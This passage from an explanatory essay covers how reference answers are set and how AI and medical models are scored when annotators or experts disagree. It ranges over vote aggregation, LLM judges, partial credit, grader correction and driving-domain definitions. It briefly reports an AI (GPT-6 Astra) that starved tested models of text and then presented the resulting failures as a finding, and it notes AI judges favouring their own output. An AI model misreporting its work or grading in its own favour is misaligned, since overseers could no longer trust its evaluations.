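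This assumption causes trouble where people judge by different values. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid and Skene's method as "a popularity contest for labels", because it infers reliability from agreement with other annotators. If 60 people consistently find mockery of religion acceptable and 40 consistently find it offensive, the method will rate the 40 as poor annotators and assign high confidence to the opinion of the 60. It will return an answer for almost any question whose answers fall into categories. For *DAiSEE* (2016), researchers used it to decide how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people looked in about 9,000 video clips.

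### Experts and outcomes in medicine

In medicine, the reference answer is called the reference standard. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2012), its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in scans, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to explain how they set this standard. The standard may come from another device, an established test such as a biopsy, a follow-up examination or the opinion of clinicians. A manufacturer that uses clinicians should report how many there were, their qualifications and how it combined their opinions.

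*Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of combining doctors' opinions on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease graded from photographs of the retina. In the first, three retinal specialists graded the photographs separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The second, a majority vote of ophthalmologists, found only 84% of the cases of at least moderate disease identified by that consensus. The researchers' algorithm found 97% but also raised more false alarms.

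If the ophthalmologists' vote had been the reference, the algorithm would have been marked wrong on many of the cases that only it and the specialists caught. The discussions seem to have helped mainly by correcting oversights. Adjudication and majority vote differed most often because of a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is hard to see but easy to accept once a colleague points it out. Discussion would probably not resolve disagreements about values so easily, and a panel's consensus on them may only reflect who argued longest.

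A simpler form of adjudication is to let the most senior person decide. Walter and Irwig, in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk from Misclassified Data* (1988), warn that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Suppose the senior doctor gets 90% of yes/no diagnoses right, a model gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. The model then appears to be wrong 14% of the time, almost three times its real error rate. A model that always gave the doctor's answer would appear to make no mistakes, even though it would be wrong 10% of the time.

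Using a later outcome as the reference answer avoids relying on anyone's reading of the original image, but doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them. If a model flags 100 lesions and clears 900, and doctors biopsy only the 100, they will find the model's false alarms but most of its missed melanomas will go undetected.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people see the evidence. A critique on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, discusses a 50-year-old radiologist who was short of breath and read his own chest X-ray as "consistent" with pneumonia. He later died of a heart attack, with fluid in his lungs. Several radiologists reviewed the X-ray after his death and called it consistent with fluid. One commentator had presented the case as a tragic diagnostic mistake. The critique argues that nobody can declare a mistake without a gold standard, meaning a high level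 of agreement about the criteria for the diagnosis.

This rule is demanding, and they recognise that it may prevent anyone from defining diagnostic error by outcomes. But they are right to be suspicious here, because an X-ray can be consistent with two conditions and the later readers knew how the patient had died. It would be fairer to mix the X-ray with others and show it to radiologists who don't know the outcome, since only a blind reading could establish whether the X-ray was enough to show the condition that the death revealed.

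### Rule owners and the people affected

For some questions, one organization has the authority to decide the answer. A traffic authority can decide whether a damaged sign still binds drivers, and a website can decide whether its ban on offensive comments covers jokes about rituals. Their rulings set the reference answer even if most annotators would have chosen differently. When the organization revises a rule, labels that were correct can become wrong. An organization that also builds the model has an incentive to interpret the rule in the model's favor.

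An employer sets the standard for its own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch still counts this as failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

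Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the next round. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Whether their analysis counts as a failure therefore depends on which standard is used. Further grading would not determine which standard is correct, but Epoch can choose because it will use the analysis.

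For the joke about a religious ritual, a website might give more weight to followers of the religion, since the joke is about them. Suppose 5 of 100 annotators follow the religion, roughly the same share as in the country at large. All 5 followers and 30 of the other 95 annotators mark the joke as offensive, so it passes by 65 votes to 35. If the website instead recruits 50 followers and 50 other people, and each group judges as before, about 66 of the 100 will mark it as offensive.

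*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice an explicit setting. A developer describes a jury, for example by specifying how many members should be women or belong to a certain religion. A model trained on individual annotators' past labels predicts how jurors matching that description would vote, and the system uses the jury's verdict. When practitioners composed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. But the votes are only predictions, and members of one religion can disagree about a joke as sharply as anyone else. The developer still chooses the jury, although other people can now see that choice and object to it.

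### Comparing annotators with their own later judgement

When one annotator disagrees with the rest, it would help to know whether they made a mistake or chose their label deliberately. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, using a dataset called VariErr. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A typical hard case would be deciding whether "a man is giving a concert" follows from "a man is holding a guitar on a stage". The annotators also wrote their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged whether each combination of label and reason made sense, without knowing whose it was.

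This second round allows two definitions of error. Under the first, the shared answer for each pair is the label that received the most approval in that round, and any other label is an error. Under the other, a label is an error only if the annotator who chose it later rejects both the label and their reason for it. Chew and colleagues then tested whether annotators made more errors on ambiguous pairs, meaning pairs for which annotators had accepted more than one label as valid.

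Ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by 9.05 when labels were judged against the shared answer, but by 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.92) when judged against the annotators' own considered answers. For a typical annotator, ambiguity raises the fitted probability of an error from about 6% to 35% under the shared answer and lowers it from about 8% to 6% under the annotator's own. Annotators mostly stood by their labels on the ambiguous pairs, even when others had chosen differently.

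Self-declared error is lower on ambiguous pairs partly because of how the study defines ambiguity. For example, three annotators might choose "neither" while a fourth chooses "follows", a label none of the others would ever accept. If the fourth annotator stands by the label two months later, the pair has two accepted labels and counts as ambiguous, and that annotator has made no error by their own standard. If they reject it, the pair counts as unambiguous and they have made an error. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of ambiguity comes from the annotations, and they do not claim that ambiguity causes the errors.

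A comparison that leaves out ambiguity is more convincing. When errors were measured against the shared answer, differences between sentence pairs mattered more than differences between annotators. When errors were measured against the annotators' own answers, the sentence pairs hardly mattered, but an annotator one standard deviation above the average had more than three times the usual odds of rejecting their own work. Some pairs of annotators also approved each other's reasoning more consistently than other pairs did.

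Chew and colleagues conclude that the dataset fits individual truths better than one shared truth. With only four annotators, how much people differ is very uncertain. Two people may also agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same instructions.

### One answer or several

Researchers disagree about what to do with a settled minority opinion. Perspectivists hold that some items have several valid answers and that a dataset should keep them. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), call it a myth that every item has one correct interpretation. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish two versions of the perspectivist view. In the weak version, researchers collect many labels for each item but may still reduce them to one. In the strong version, they keep the different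 labels through training and testing.

Their best argument is that a single label throws away information needed for a fair test. If 51 of 100 people call a comment offensive, majority vote gives it the same label as a comment that all 100 call offensive. A model then receives the same penalty for calling either comment inoffensive. Dumitrache and colleagues, who include Aroyo and Welty, therefore give each possible label a score for how clearly the item expresses it. For the recording of the barking dog, "animal" scores 0.79 and "dog barking" 0.47.

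People who want one answer per item can reply that a system must either pass or fail a safety requirement. Pai's limit on missed signs, for example, can be checked only if each sign is counted as either missed or not. A car also has to either stop or keep going. Even critics of a single truth need something to compare their results with. Dumitrache and colleagues assembled a set of trusted judgements from experts and the crowd to show that their scores improved on majority vote.

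Perspectivists can still judge whether a model passes or fails. A requirement could state that the car must slow down whenever at least 10% of trained readers see a stop sign in the image. If 30 out of 100 see one and the car doesn't slow down, it has failed, and this verdict doesn't require declaring the other 70 wrong. The one-answer side could rightly object that this rule prescribes a single correct action for every image, and that someone had to choose the 10% and the readers. It still seems an improvement, because the people who set the threshold can weigh the harm of a missed stop sign against the nuisance of slowing down unnecessarily, which an annotator labelling a photograph cannot do.

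Keeping every label also keeps annotators' mistakes. Chew and colleagues treat mistakes from tiredness or distraction as noise, even when an item has several valid answers. A perspectivist therefore still has to filter them out without removing sincere minority labels.

The dispute is easier to settle for particular tasks than in general. When readers disagree about the snow-covered sign, their votes are only evidence about which sign it is. If somebody brushes the snow off, what they find should replace all the votes. No comparable fact settles whether the joke is offensive. A record of who found it offensive may be the most accurate reference available, even though the website must still decide whether to remove it.

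### AI models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model judge outputs instead. They usually check this judge by collecting several human ratings for each item in a sample, combining them into one "gold" label per item, and measuring how often the judge agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can lead developers to pick the wrong judge when an item has more than one reasonable rating.

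A gold label can mislead when raters are forced to choose one answer. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 40 could defend either. If those 40 all answer "no", the gold label is "not toxic" by 70 votes to 30, even though 70 people also considered "yes" reasonable. A judge that rates both answers as defensible but picks "yes" will be marked wrong, while one that misses the toxic reading altogether and answers "no" will be marked right.

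Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. A judge that resolves unclear cases differently from people may block the wrong outputs or misstate how often the model under test produces toxic text.

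One remedy is to ask raters for every option they consider reasonable. Another is to add "maybe" to the form and tell raters to choose it when both answers are defensible. Someone must still decide what share of "yes" ratings makes a comment toxic, which Guerdan and colleagues call a policy determination. They also require an evaluator who uses an AI judge to decide whose opinion counts by naming the population whose ratings the judge should reproduce, such as all users in a region or licensed radiologists.

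A judge may also be biased. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standard. A developer who replaced Epoch's graders with one of these models could therefore have recorded some failures as successes. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it.

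Using several judges from different companies should reduce the effect of any one model's bias toward its own output. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends applying Dawid and Skene's method to such a panel when the models have different systematic biases. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors, as the skin-lesion networks did. When they do, the method will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy and assign a high probability to the wrong answer. Human ratings on a random sample can reveal this if the sample includes items on which all the judges agreed.

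## Scoring a model when the reference answer is uncertain

Suppose three of five annotators label the half-covered sign a stop sign and the other two label it a no-entry sign. A majority vote makes "stop" the reference answer, so a detector that reports "no entry" gets no credit. Stutz and colleagues propose that the score should reflect the uncertainty about the correct label.

### From votes to partial credit

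Their method starts from plausibilities, their term for the probabilities of each label given the input. In the simplest version, we can think of a label's plausibility as the share of a very large pool of similar annotators who would choose that label. Nobody can observe these shares, but the five votes are evidence about them. Some shares would make a 3–2 split likely and others would make it very unlikely, so the votes give us a probability distribution, called a posterior, over the possible plausibilities.

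The certainty of a label is the probability that it ranks first. If λ stands for the plausibilities and b for the annotations,

Certainty(y; b) = Pr(y = argmax_j λ_j | b),

where argmax_j λ_j is the label with the largest plausibility. A model that outputs y earns this certainty as its credit for the item. Its uncertainty-adjusted accuracy over n test items is the average credit:

UA-accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i Certainty(f(x_i); b_i).

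If the model may give several guesses, its credit is the probability that the top-ranked label is among them. To estimate this probability, a computer draws many sets of plausibilities from the posterior and counts how often the guesses include the top-ranked label.

With two labels we can do the calculation by hand. Let p be the plausibility of "stop", and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the vote. After three votes for "stop" and two for "no entry", the posterior is a Beta(4,3) distribution, whose density is 60p³(1 − p)². "Stop" ranks first when p is above one half, so its certainty is

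∫ from ½ to 1 of 60p³(1 − p)² dp = 42/64 ≈ 0.66.

| Votes | Credit for the majority label | Credit for the minority label |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 63/64 = 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4–1 | 57/64 = 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3–2 | 42/64 = 0.66 | 0.34 |

After the 3–2 vote, a detector therefore scores 0.34 for reporting "no entry" and 0.66 for reporting "stop", whereas majority vote would give it 0 and 1. On a test with one image from each row, a model that always chose the majority label would score 0.84, which is the maximum. That maximum depends on the votes, so a score of 0.80 may be poor on one test set and close to the best possible on another.

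The credit also depends on how far we trust the annotators. Stutz and colleagues include a reliability parameter, γ, that multiplies the vote counts. Setting γ to 2 treats each annotator as two who agree, which raises the certainty of "stop" after the 3–2 vote from 0.66 to 0.73. With γ at 10, it is 0.92. As γ grows without limit, the certainty approaches 1, so majority vote is the special case in which we trust the annotators completely. The right value of γ is hard to establish, so Stutz and colleagues vary it and report how the scores change.

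More annotators have the same effect as a larger γ. If 500 people split 300 to 200, the certainty of "stop" is above 0.9999, and a detector that reports "no entry" scores almost nothing even though two in five people agree with it. Certainty measures how sure we are about which label leads, so it captures annotation uncertainty but can miss inherent ambiguity altogether. Another rule would score each label by its average plausibility under the posterior. "No entry" would then score 0.43 after the 3–2 vote and 0.40 after the 300–200 vote. This rule seems better for the joke about a religious ritual, where the minority may have a settled opinion. For the sign, neither number is the probability that a no-entry sign is under the snow, since the votes record only how people interpret the photograph.

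On an easy benchmark, uncertainty about the reference answer affects few items. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and researchers have collected about 50 human labels for each of its 10,000 test images. Stutz and colleagues found 178 images with a certainty below 0.99. In the first version of their paper, they give this as roughly 0.2% of the examples, but 178 out of 10,000 is 1.8%. They compare the figure with recent improvements in accuracy on CIFAR-10, which are often smaller than 0.2%, so the correct percentage strengthens their point.

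### What changes in a medical test set

The main study uses photographs of skin conditions from clinics in California and Hawaii. The test set has 1,939 cases, each reviewed by at least three dermatologists, who listed the conditions they considered possible and their confidence in each. The researchers turned these lists into rankings over 419 conditions, allowing ties.

Earlier work on the same data used a points system to turn the rankings into one answer. A doctor's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and tied conditions share the points. In one case, the lists of six dermatologists give 2.83 points to hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and 2.33 to melanoma, so hemangioma becomes the reference answer. Two models each name three conditions. Both count as correct because they include hemangioma, but only one also includes melanoma.

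Stutz and colleagues replace the points system with two statistical models. The first treats the points as votes and builds a posterior from them, as in the example of the sign. The second, the Plackett–Luce model, assumes that each doctor fills in the list by drawing conditions one at a time, with more plausible conditions more likely to come first. The output that includes melanoma scores 0.99 under the first model and 1 under the second, while the output that omits it scores 0.52 and 0.70. Both statistical models reveal a difference between the outputs that the single answer hid, but their scores for the worse output differ by 0.18, and we can't determine from the photograph or the doctors' lists which score is right.

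In at least a quarter of the cases, the certainty of the leading condition was well below 1. To measure how this affects a model's overall score, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of plausibilities for the whole test set and scored the same model on the same photographs against each set. Its top-3 accuracy, which counts a case as correct if the leading condition is among the model's three guesses, varied by up to 4% between the least and most favourable draws. Scores against the single answer were typically higher than the adjusted ones and had no such range.

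Under a stricter measure, the model's top two or three conditions must match the top two or three in the reference. Scores were much lower on this measure, and the four models in the study ranked differently. A developer who selects a model by its first-choice accuracy may therefore pick one whose second and third suggestions are poor. Stutz and colleagues worry that seemingly random suggestions there could confuse or frighten patients.

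The uncertainty also affects which cases count as high-risk. The dataset assigns each condition a low, medium or high risk, and most cases had some evidence for more than one level. Melanoma is high-risk, but the doctors could not settle the diagnosis in the case with the six lists, so it is unclear whether a failure on that case belongs in a tally of high-risk failures. An engineer would have to decide how to count such cases before putting a failure rate for high-risk cases into an FMEA.

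In an informal review, two dermatologists looked through some of the least certain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The statistical models could not have identified these causes, because they use only the doctors' lists, not the photographs. Like Dawid and Skene's method, they cannot detect a mistake that all the annotators share. If all five people give the sign the same wrong label because of the snow, that label gets a certainty of 0.98.

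### When experts score like coin-tossers

Uncertain reference answers also limit how well people can score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model this with a coin toss. They assume that if three out of five experts choose a label, another expert with similar training has a 60% chance of choosing it. On a test of such items, an expert's expected accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for someone who answers yes/no questions at random. The expert has less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 items. If nine out of ten experts agree on each item, that chance is 99%.

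A test of the assumption used 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled each X-ray to provide the reference answer, and three others read it independently. Where the five agreed completely, the other three matched them 95% of the time. Where the five split 3–2, the match was 63%, close to the 60% expected from the coin toss.

Disagreement in the reference panel most clearly affects the comparison between radiologists and models for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 combines precision, the share of a reader's reported findings that are correct, with recall, the share of actual findings that the reader reports. When the panel agreed, the three radiologists had an F1 of 0.98, more than 0.22 higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. When the panel split 3–2, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the four models tested stayed at about 0.76. On the split cases alone, the models would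 appear slightly better than the radiologists at detecting these devices.

An average over all cases can mislead in the same way. Earlier studies of this dataset reported an F1 of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists, and described the model as performing at expert level. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, since real differences in skill are clearest where the experts agree.

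This is good advice for comparing models, but the results need careful reading. Five votes give only a rough measure of agreement. If 80% of all radiologists would give an item the same label, five of them will agree completely 33% of the time and split 3–2 in favour of that label 20% of the time, so each band mixes items with different underlying levels of agreement. Some bands may also be small, which makes their scores noisy. In a band of 12 items, an expert with a 60% chance of matching the label on each item has more than a one-in-five chance of matching at least 9.

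F1 is also lower for rare findings, even when the rate of agreement is the same. Suppose the majority reports a certain disease in 10 of 1,000 X-rays, and a radiologist matches the majority 90% of the time. The radiologist finds 9 of the 10 but also reports the disease in 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of the reported cases are correct and F1 is 0.15. If half the X-rays showed the disease, the same radiologist would have an F1 of 0.90. A table of scores by agreement therefore needs to include how common the finding is in each band.

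A low score on split cases is also weak evidence of poor skill, because the reference answer there is the opinion of three people out of five. A radiologist or model that always gave the true diagnosis would lose marks whenever those three were wrong. We would need an outcome such as a biopsy to identify such a radiologist or model.

### Correcting for a fallible grader

Many tests collect just one verdict per output, so there is no disagreement to analyse. If we know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, we can still correct the overall score.

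Suppose a grader marks a model's outputs as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the model's true accuracy and r the share of outputs that the grader accepts. The grader accepts a correct output with probability s and an incorrect one with probability α. The accepted outputs are a mixture of the two kinds,

r = sθ + α(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α)/(s − α).

If a grader accepts 95% of correct outputs (s = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (α = 0.10), and accepts 90% of a model's outputs overall, the model's implied accuracy is (0.90 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.94. The raw score of 0.90 is too low because most of the outputs are correct, so the grader wrongly rejects more outputs than it wrongly accepts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI judges and traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening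 tests. The formula also works for a human grader.

The corrected score is only as good as the estimates of s and α. If s were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same acceptance rate would imply an accuracy of 100%, and with an s below 0.90 the formula would return an impossible number. Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the estimate:

Var(θ) ≈ [r(1 − r)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀] / (s − α)².

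M is the number of graded outputs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of known correct and known incorrect outputs used to measure s and α. With 10,000 graded outputs, 200 known correct ones and 100 known incorrect ones, the 94% estimate has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about s, so checking the grader on more known cases would reduce it, but grading another 10,000 outputs would hardly help.

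Finding known cases is the hard part because someone has to establish the right answers by a better method than the one being corrected. A biopsy can provide the right answer for a doctor who reads photographs, but nothing comparable exists for the joke about a ritual.

The formula also corrects only the average. In the example, 10% of the outputs are rejected by the grader.

Of all outputs, 4.7% are correct but rejected and 5.3% are incorrect and rejected, so a rejected output has a 47% chance of being correct. If an investigator opened a failure report for every rejection, almost half the reports would concern correct outputs. An accepted output is correct more than 99% of the time.

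For an AI judge, the gap between s and α matters more than how often the judge is right. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will look accurate when the model under test is usually correct, but its verdicts provide little information. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels to measure and correct the judge than to check a random sample of answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but measuring and correcting it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. On a benchmark with images, no pairing saved any labels.

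### Rankings and sets of answers

Developers often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another model. Scoring against the majority vote can make this comparison depend on which annotators were used. If five annotators split 3–2 and we keep a random three of them, the majority flips 30% of the time, and the model's credit for that item switches between 0 and 1.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) measure this instability by ranking the models using all the annotators, ranking them again using a random subset, and comparing the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If one pair out of three swaps, tau is 1/3. A scoring method's stability is its average tau over many random subsets.

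Their own method estimates each annotator's error rates, much as Dawid and Skene do, but does not turn the resulting probabilities into one label. Each output may be incorrect, partly correct or correct, worth for example 0, 0.5 or 1. If γ_ic is now the probability that output i belongs to level c, and v(c) is the value of that level, the output's credit is

credit(i) = Σ_c γ_ic v(c),

and a model's score is its average credit. An output with a 20% chance of being incorrect, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.65. A change of annotators moves this number gradually, so close votes are less likely to reorder the models.

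Bonagiri and colleagues report that their method gives more stable rankings than majority vote in simulations and on several human-annotated datasets, including 6,712 judgements of six models by 65 people. Two of their four datasets contain only two systems each, so they are weak tests of a ranking. They also state that a single item decided by one vote is enough to make majority vote unstable on average, but their argument also requires the models' scores to be close, since one flipped item cannot reorder two models that are 30 points apart. The guarantee for their method assumes that its model of the annotators is correct and that the number of items grows without limit. A stable ranking can also be inaccurate, because annotators who share a bias will produce the same wrong ranking whichever of them we keep.

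A model can also show uncertainty by outputting a set of answers, as a doctor does with a differential diagnosis. Conformal prediction sizes these sets so that they contain the reference answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. The developer runs the model on a collection of labelled images, notes the probability the model gave each reference answer, and sets a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new image, the system outputs every label whose probability reaches the threshold. The 90% rate holds on average for new images from the same source.

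The guarantee covers only the kind of label used to set the threshold. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on every image and the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The voted label always has a probability of 0.6, so a threshold set with voted labels is 0.6, and each set contains only the voted label. These sets include a new annotator's label only 60% of the time.

Stutz and colleagues (2023) found this problem in skin-condition data in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. When sets were calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage, their coverage of the experts' annotations fell short of that target by 10% on average. To fix this, they draw several labels at random for each calibration image, in proportion to the experts' opinions. In the 60–40 example, two-fifths of the calibration labels would then have a probability of 0.4, so the threshold would fall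 to 0.4 and every set would contain both labels.

Larger sets reflect the uncertainty better, but they make failure harder to define. A set that lists all 419 skin conditions is useless, even though it always includes the correct one. If the target is for sets to include the correct condition 72% of the time, they should miss it 28% of the time, so a single miss does not show that the system is violating its specification.

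### Where to put the pass mark

Partial credit postpones the decision about what counts as failure, but a manufacturer still has to decide whether to release the system. For a single output, a tester can allow a verdict of "undetermined" alongside pass and fail, and might record a failure only if the certainty of the model's label is below 0.05. With five annotators and the uniform prior, this requires all five to have chosen the other label. Three unanimous annotators would be too few, because the label that nobody chose would still have a certainty of 1/16, or about 0.06. Four would be enough, because that certainty would fall to 1/32, or about 0.03.

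For a whole test, the tester can require the model to pass under every plausible set of reference answers. Suppose the requirement is 90% top-3 accuracy and a model scores between 88% and 92% depending on which set is used. The tester can't conclude that the model meets the requirement or that it fails. If the reference answers are uncertain because the photographs leave out relevant information, adding more photographs of the same quality would not narrow this range.

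Another option is to compare the model with the experts. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses cases that three dermatologists had all reviewed, so one dermatologist can be left out and compared with the models. That dermatologist's score could then be the pass mark. The choice of cases affects how demanding this is. The evaluation uses 78 of the 318 cases that all three considered gradable, and these have more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the other 240. Matching an individual expert on cases like these may be a low bar. On the X-rays with a 3–2 split, for example, a model would equal the radiologists by matching the majority only 63% of the time.

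A pass mark based on harm avoids this problem. Let q be the probability that a stop sign is present, L_miss the harm of driving past one, and L_slow the cost of slowing down for nothing. Slowing down is the better choice when q × L_miss is greater than (1 − q) × L_slow, or

q > L_slow/(L_slow + L_miss).

A threshold of 10% is right if a missed stop sign is nine times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%. This calculation needs the probability that the sign is there, which may differ from the share of annotators who see one. Someone should therefore compare the two on signs that have since been brushed clean.

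Statisticians can work out what each threshold implies, but they have no special authority to decide how many needless slowdowns are acceptable to avoid one missed sign. The manufacturer should propose that number and give its reasons, and a regulator who answers to the people at risk should be able to reject it. In medicine, even the reference standard rests partly on such judgements. Mermel (2021) notes in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that opinion and practice determine what qualifies as one.

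Whoever sets the pass mark should fix it, the statistical model and the value of γ before the test, so that a developer cannot choose them to suit the result. For example, if the threshold for failure is 0.10 and a detector reports "no entry" after the 3–2 vote, the result is undetermined when γ is 1, because that label has a certainty of 0.34, but the detector has failed when γ is 10, because the certainty is then 0.08.

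## Where the operational domain ends

A pass mark for the half-covered sign applies only if the detector's developer committed to making it work in snow. The operational design domain should record that commitment. If the domain excludes snow, the first question about a misread sign is why the detector was being used in snow.

In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sets out how to describe such a domain for automated cars. The attributes fall into three groups. Scenery covers what stays in place, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity, and dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. For each attribute, the author writes statements that include some values, exclude others or make one attribute depend on another. A short domain for the car with the sign detector might look like this:

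| Group | Attribute | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Region and road type | Include motorways and main roads in one country; exclude roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Include up to 10 mm per hour |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Exclude night |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Include cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Dynamic elements | The car's speed | Include up to 70 mph when dry and 40 mph in rain |

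Khastgir (2020) uses the speed rule as an example in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British forerunner of the ISO standard.

The table doesn't mention hail. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two conventions for such gaps, both from the standards association ASAM. A restrictive definition excludes everything its author doesn't list, and a permissive one includes everything its author doesn't exclude. If the detector misses a sign in a hailstorm, the failure is inside the domain under a permissive definition and outside it under a restrictive one. An author who uses broad terms can also include more than they intended. Under Khastgir's rules, anyone who names a broad attribute has to cover everything beneath it, so "motorways" includes those with active traffic management, where speed limits can change on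 electronic signs.

Software can catch some mistakes in the definition of a domain. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO attributes into a template that rejects lane widths outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres and requires a choice between driving on the left and the right. These checks find gaps in the document, but they don't show whether a car is on a road that fits it. ISO also accepts that no practical domain covers everything a car will meet where it is deployed, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the car crosses it.

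### From weather to pixels

The domain is defined by physical conditions such as rainfall, but the detector receives only pixels. Nobody can tell precisely from a photograph whether rain is falling at 10 mm per hour, because the same rain looks different on a clean windscreen, on a dirty one and in the glare of headlights.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats a domain as a collection of statements that pick out a subset of all possible conditions. Let D be that subset, and let c(w) be the image that the camera takes in condition w. The images that the detector should handle are then

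X = {c(w) : w is in D}.

The domain may permit some rain but exclude grease on the lens, even though the two can produce the same blurred image of a sign. That image belongs to X because permitted rain can produce it, but when grease is the cause, the car is outside its domain. Pai's definition depends only on whether the image belongs to X, so it would classify both cases the same way. The car needs another source of information, such as a rain sensor, to tell them apart.

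Some engineers add limits on the image itself. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023), guidelines from a US carmakers' working group, gives an example specification for a vehicle detector. The detector must work "under all weather conditions" at up to 100 metres, but the image must also have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels and less than 20 pixels of motion blur. For an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, 30 decibels means that pixels typically differ from those of a clean image by about 8 levels. If heavy rain pushes the image below this limit and the detector misses a lorry, it has failed under the weather clause but not the image clause, and the example doesn't settle which prevails. A car on the road also can't calculate the ratio, because that requires a clean version of the same image, which testers have when they add the noise themselves.

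### Allowed, familiar and reliable inputs

When engineers explain an error by calling the input "out of distribution", they may be confusing three separate properties: whether the written domain allows the input, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model is reliable on inputs of that kind. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates these properties in a study of software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

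Training data can extend well beyond the written domain. The runway detector's domain includes a cone of approach paths, with the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles of it. Of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset, only 7,868, or 64%, lay inside the cone. A model trained on all of them would have been trained on many views that the developer never claimed it could handle. If it missed a runway in one of those views, the miss would not contradict the developer's claims, and an investigator should ask why the system passed the image to the model.

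A model can also work about as well outside its domain as inside it. Dario and colleagues trained a runway detector only on images from inside the cone, then tested it on 2,212 new images. Their figures imply that it made mistakes on about 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, under a strict rule for how closely it had to locate the runway. The developer still hasn't promised that the system works outside the boundary, but good results there may tempt pilots to rely on it. A developer who learns of this should either test the wider domain properly or enforce the limit.

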